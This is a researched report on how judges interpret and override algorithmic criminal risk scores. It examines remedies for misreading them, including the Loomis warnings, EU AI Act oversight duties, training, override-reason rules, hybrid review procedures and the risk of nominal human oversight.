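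So judges override scores even where there is little gap to notice, which means overrides can't measure how many judges have noticed the gap. The judge who objected to a young man's score of 2 for new criminal activity did so because the judge had misread the score. A judge who discounts a score while misunderstanding it may still reach a sound decision by luck.

The evidence best supports a modest version of each reading. Some users misunderstand what a score measures, though nobody has counted how many of them are judges. Many judges notice that scores leave out facts they care about, since they say so repeatedly and without prompting. It is much less clear that they distinguish a score that leaves out a relevant fact from one that measures something other than what they must decide. The direct evidence on this is very limited: eight judges thinking aloud, interviews in three cities that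 had volunteered to try the PSA early, and written comments from one state. Neither Yacoby's team nor DeMichele's set out to ask judges what the law required them to find and whether the score could establish it.

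## Warnings, training and review rules meant to prevent misreading

Courts and legislators have tried several ways to stop people misreading scores, each aimed at a different mistake. A judge may not know what a score measures, may trust it too much, or may reject it for a bad reason. A remedy for one mistake can make another worse. For example, warning judges against trusting a tool too much could lead them to ignore it when it is right.

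### The warnings in Loomis

When the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, it also ordered that any background report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that these had to flag the tool's "limitations and cautions". Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, a case summary, lists the tool's secret method and the state of its validation among the subjects. The opinion itself sets out five cautions:

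| What the warning tells the judge | What the judge still can't work out |
|---|---|
| The maker doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors | Whether the secrecy hides a fault |
| Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a high-risk individual | How much the group's rate should count |
| Some studies question whether scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | Whether this defendant's score is too high, and by how much |
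| The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on people in Wisconsin | Whether local rates are higher or lower |
| The maker didn't develop the tool for sentencing | Which parts of a sentence it could still inform |

A judge who reads all five warnings knows to be careful, but can't tell how much to discount the score. Suppose she would otherwise take decile 8 to mean a 43% chance of a new arrest, as in New York. The warning about validation gives her no reason to prefer 30% to 55%, because an unchecked tool could overstate or understate the risk.

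A more useful warning would state the size and direction of a known error. For the drunk drivers whose risk COMPAS overestimated in New York, a report could give the actual rearrest rate for people convicted of the same offense with the same score, and the judge could use that figure instead. But this first requires local research, which Wisconsin didn't have in 2016.

The court's instructions for using the score are also hard to apply. The majority used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, as Chief Justice Roggensack complained in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, and neither word specifies how much a score may change a defendant's sentence.

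Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged fifty past cases. The warnings changed how confident participants felt and how likely they thought defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also didn't make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

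The researchers then rewrote the warnings in plain language and told participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were, but the results were essentially the same. Showing more cases of violent crime didn't help either. Giving participants feedback and paying them for correct answers had only a small effect. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payments, participants followed the advice less often, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth.

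This is good evidence that the warnings don't help laypeople tell good predictions from bad ones, but weaker evidence about judges who depend heavily on a score. In the related experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people rarely changed their predictions after seeing a program's advice, so a warning could have reduced their reliance only slightly. A judge who usually relies on the score might respond more to a warning, though nobody has shown that she would discount it in the right cases.

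### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, imposes duties on the makers and users of AI systems in areas it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), interpret that output correctly, decide not to use it, and stop the system if necessary.

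For a judge, this might mean a screen that explains what event a score predicts, reminds her of automation bias and lets her depart from the recommendation. The article concerns what an overseer is *able* to do. It doesn't limit how often overseers may follow wrong advice, so a maker could provide all these features and judges could still accept scores without question.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that judicial authorities use to help establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case, as Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) explains in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*. Gültekin-Várkonyi thinks the list clearly covers tools that make predictions to support decisions in criminal courts. But a tool must first count as an "AI system", as datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, and Gültekin-Várkonyi notes that some legal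 tools with fixed rules may not. A points table like the PSA's might therefore fall outside Article 14 if a European court used one, even though people can misread it as easily as a more advanced model.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for high-risk uses such as those in courts now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Some tools that courts already use may have longer, since the deadline for public authorities' systems to comply in any event is 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy.

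One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Makers who follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on how organizations manage quality, and were still developing the others. So a maker has no official standard to follow for showing that its tool keeps judges alert to automation bias.

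### Why awareness may not be enough

Berger and colleagues separate two things that affect how well someone uses advice: the ability to tell good advice from bad, and a general readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality. Reminding a judge that people trust machines too much plausibly reduces the readiness without improving the ability, because the reminder gives the judge no information about whether a particular score is wrong.

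Their data show what could happen then. Suppose a warning had made people in the ten datasets a third less likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. For every 1,000 decisions, the numbers would be roughly:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's correct answer | 71 | 47 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 26 | 17 |

Even though the warning worked as intended, it would prevent nine mistakes and cause 24, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The same warning could improve decisions if the tool were usually wrong when it disagreed with the judge. A court therefore needs to know how its tool compares with its judges before it can tell whether to encourage more or less trust in the tool.

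Explaining the tool's answers doesn't reliably solve the problem. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 experimental conditions in which an AI gave reasons or other information to support its judgment. They found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. None of those conditions involved crime.

Awareness could still help a judge who would otherwise not check anything. If the 21-year-old accused of stealing a car has another man's pending charge on his record, a judge who distrusts his score of 5 may open the file and find the mistake. But a more specific instruction, such as asking the defense lawyer whether every charge on the list belongs to the defendant, would prompt the same check without making her distrust accurate scores.

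### Printing the error rate

Labels like "high" leave readers to guess the probability, so an obvious remedy is to print it along with how often the prediction is wrong. Because a percentage alone often doesn't change decisions, the error rate is meant to remind judges that the prediction is wrong for some people.

A judge needs the error rate for people with the same label as the defendant, not the tool's overall accuracy. A report in New York could include a sentence such as "Of 100 people with this label, 54 had a new arrest within two years and 46 did not."

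Experiments so far have mostly given people a program's overall accuracy, which is less useful than the error rate for a particular score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants only the overall accuracy, and not that three-quarters of the program's mistakes on those cases were predictions that someone would not reoffend when they did. Someone who knew that would have had reason to doubt those predictions in particular. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants also learned that the predictions had low accuracy, and it made no difference to their bail decisions. The results show that a general statement about accuracy has little effect, but leave open whether an error rate for the defendant's own score would have more.

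### Training

Training is meant to correct misunderstandings about what a score measures. A short course could presumably fix a simple mistake, like the one made by the judge who took a forecast of new arrests for a count of current charges. Training seems less likely to work for harder ideas, because judges in the think-aloud study who could repeat an explanation after a presentation still misapplied it when they decided a case.

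Since February 2025, the EU has required organizations that make or use AI systems to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use a system in an informed way and recognize the harm it could do. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that this training duty still applies although the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on oversight, are on hold. The duty covers systems at every level of risk, so it may apply to legal tools that Article 14 doesn't cover.

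Courts can largely decide for themselves what to teach. Gültekin-Várkonyi writes that the EU's AI Office won't set requirements for particular fields, because the training depends on context. The European Commission keeps a public collection of AI literacy practices, but Gültekin-Várkonyi found none for legal AI. She offers a questionnaire as a starting point, on topics such as bias, how well staff can explain a system's output and whether the system saves time. She doesn't test whether using it helps people read scores better.

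American guidance is similarly new. In March 2026, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organization, published a framework to help agencies decide whether and how to use AI. The council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to three hypothetical uses: police reports, public defenders' work, and tools that classify people in state prisons. The last is the closest to a risk score, but prison staff would use it rather than judges.

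Practice with feedback might teach more than a lecture, though volunteers in experiments were no more likely to follow a program after learning the outcome of every case. Judges get far less feedback than that, but a training course could provide some by using old cases with known outcomes. Trainers could include a few cases with a mistake in the record and count how many mistakes the judges catch.

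### Giving reasons for an override

Some proposals would require judges to write down why they depart from a recommendation. The requirement is meant to prevent careless overrides, such as when a judge holds an old conviction against someone even though the score already counts it. If the form lists convictions among the tool's factors, a judge who writes "two earlier convictions" as a reason might notice the double counting, and so might an appeals court.

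*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, suggests that a review rule would catch many departures from a tool's recommendations. The researchers found that judges often depart from recommendations because they penalize criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool does. Judges also differed widely. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, earlier occupation and area all helped predict how often the judge followed recommendations, but nothing the researchers could observe about the judges explained the other half of the variation.

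Judges who often followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges who seldom did. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow recommendations followed them more often, courts could release more people and reduce these disparities without harming public safety.

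The findings support releasing more of the people the tool recommends for release, but they don't show that the judges who did so understood the scores better. A judge who released everybody without reading any reports would follow every release recommendation. The findings also don't show what would happen if judges followed recommendations to detain more often. A rule that discouraged all overrides equally could therefore do harm that this study wouldn't have detected.

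Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes agreeing with the tool the easier choice. In the volunteer experiments, people followed a program more when disagreeing with it could cost them money, and extra paperwork may similarly discourage a busy judge from disagreeing. If the tool's recommendation is mistakenly based on another man's pending charge, a judge who accepts it writes nothing and nobody reviews the mistake. A court could ask for a short reason whether the judge agrees or disagrees, or check a random sample of cases where the judge agreed.

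Written reasons may also differ from the real ones, as the experiment on a defendant's likability showed. None of the court studies described earlier isolates the effect of requiring written reasons, so the benefits of such a rule are plausible but unproven.

### Recording the judge's own estimate first

A court could also hide the score until the judge has written down her own estimate. This is meant to prevent anchoring and to keep her from believing that the score only confirmed what she already thought. It would also give the court a record of how much scores influence its judges, which it can't get from final decisions.

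Suppose the judge reads the young man's file, puts his chance of a new arrest at 15%, and then sees that 40% of people with his score are rearrested. The difference gives her a reason to look at the nine factors, where she may find the pending charge that isn't his. This check works only if her own estimate didn't rely on the same false record.

Tests of this rule have had mixed results. It improved predictions in one of the volunteer experiments but made almost no difference in another. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it even when the tool is right.

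Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called a *hybrid confirmation tree*, which doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind. A person and an AI assess the case separately. If their answers match, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

The final answer is right whenever at least two of the three are right. Suppose that people are right 60% of the time, as the volunteers in one experiment on rearrest were, that the tool is right 67% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

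| How the procedure reaches the right answer | Chance |
|---|---|
| The first person and the tool are both right | 0.60 × 0.67 = 40.2% |
| The first person is right, the tool is wrong, and the second person is right | 0.60 × 0.33 × 0.60 = 11.9% |
| The first person is wrong, the tool is right, and the second person is right | 0.40 × 0.67 × 0.60 = 16.1% |
| **Total** | **68.2%** |

That is much better than one person alone, but barely better than copying the tool. In practice, people and tools often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same facts, so the benefit could be smaller.

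To test the procedure, Berger and colleagues reused answers from earlier experiments. They paired participants who had judged the same case without the AI's help, and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI. The rearrest data came from the Pennsylvania experiment and covered 271 laypeople and 1,983 cases, with a tool that was right 67% of the time. The procedure was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than giving people the tool's advice, and it needed the second person in 38% of cases.

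The people who received advice in that comparison had already recorded their own prediction and could then revise it, so recording an estimate first was not enough by itself to produce the gain. The benefit was also smaller for more accurate participants. It was 11.5 points for the least accurate third, about three for the middle third, and 0.4 for the most accurate third, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If judges predict better than the average volunteer, they may gain little.

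The procedure works by following the AI more often, including when it is wrong. Across all ten datasets, the cases in which the AI disagreed with the first person came out roughly as follows, for every 1,000 decisions:

| The AI was | Decisions | Followed the AI after receiving its advice | Second person sided with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| Wrong | 130 | 26 | 69 |

The second person accepted many more of the AI's correct answers, but also more than twice as many of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than not. A judge might still prefer the less accurate method if the extra mistakes meant jailing harmless people and the judge considered that much worse than mistakenly releasing someone.

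Nobody has tried the procedure in live hearings, where a second judge would have to hear the case and would know from being called in that the first judge and the tool had disagreed. The procedure also does not catch mistakes that the judge and the tool share. If both count the false pending charge against the young man, they agree, and no second judge reviews the case. It also settles only yes-or-no predictions, while a bail judge has to choose conditions and explain them.

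### Public acceptance is not evidence of careful review

People tend to think it is unfair for a machine to decide a legal case. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia studied this reaction in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) because people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. Courts might hope to avoid the problem by having a human review the machine's advice.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some participants read that a human had made the decision, others that an algorithm had, and others that a human had made the final decision after reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers also varied whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, according to a seminar announcement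 from NJB, a Dutch law journal.

Participants rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the human's. Adding a human reviewer removed this difference overall, even when the review was minimal. It removed the difference completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* that people viewed decisions by a human and an AI together much as they viewed human decisions.

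These results show that public approval is weak evidence of a review's quality. The participants in these experiments judged a description of the procedure and could not know how many mistakes the reviewer had missed. Suppose two courts use the same tool, but one judge reads each file and asks the lawyers whether the record is correct, while the other glances at the recommendation and approves it. If the public considers both courts equally fair, nobody can tell from its approval which court would catch the false pending charge.

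Chen and colleagues warn of *human-washing*, in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A court could easily gain public acceptance by adding a reviewer without giving them time to do the review, and would then face little pressure to improve the process.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* say that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so adding a reviewer won't exempt a tool from regulation. Makers and users of a high-risk system must provide human involvement. To find out whether it helps, a court would have to measure the reviewers' mistakes, for example by giving them practice files with known errors and counting how many they find.
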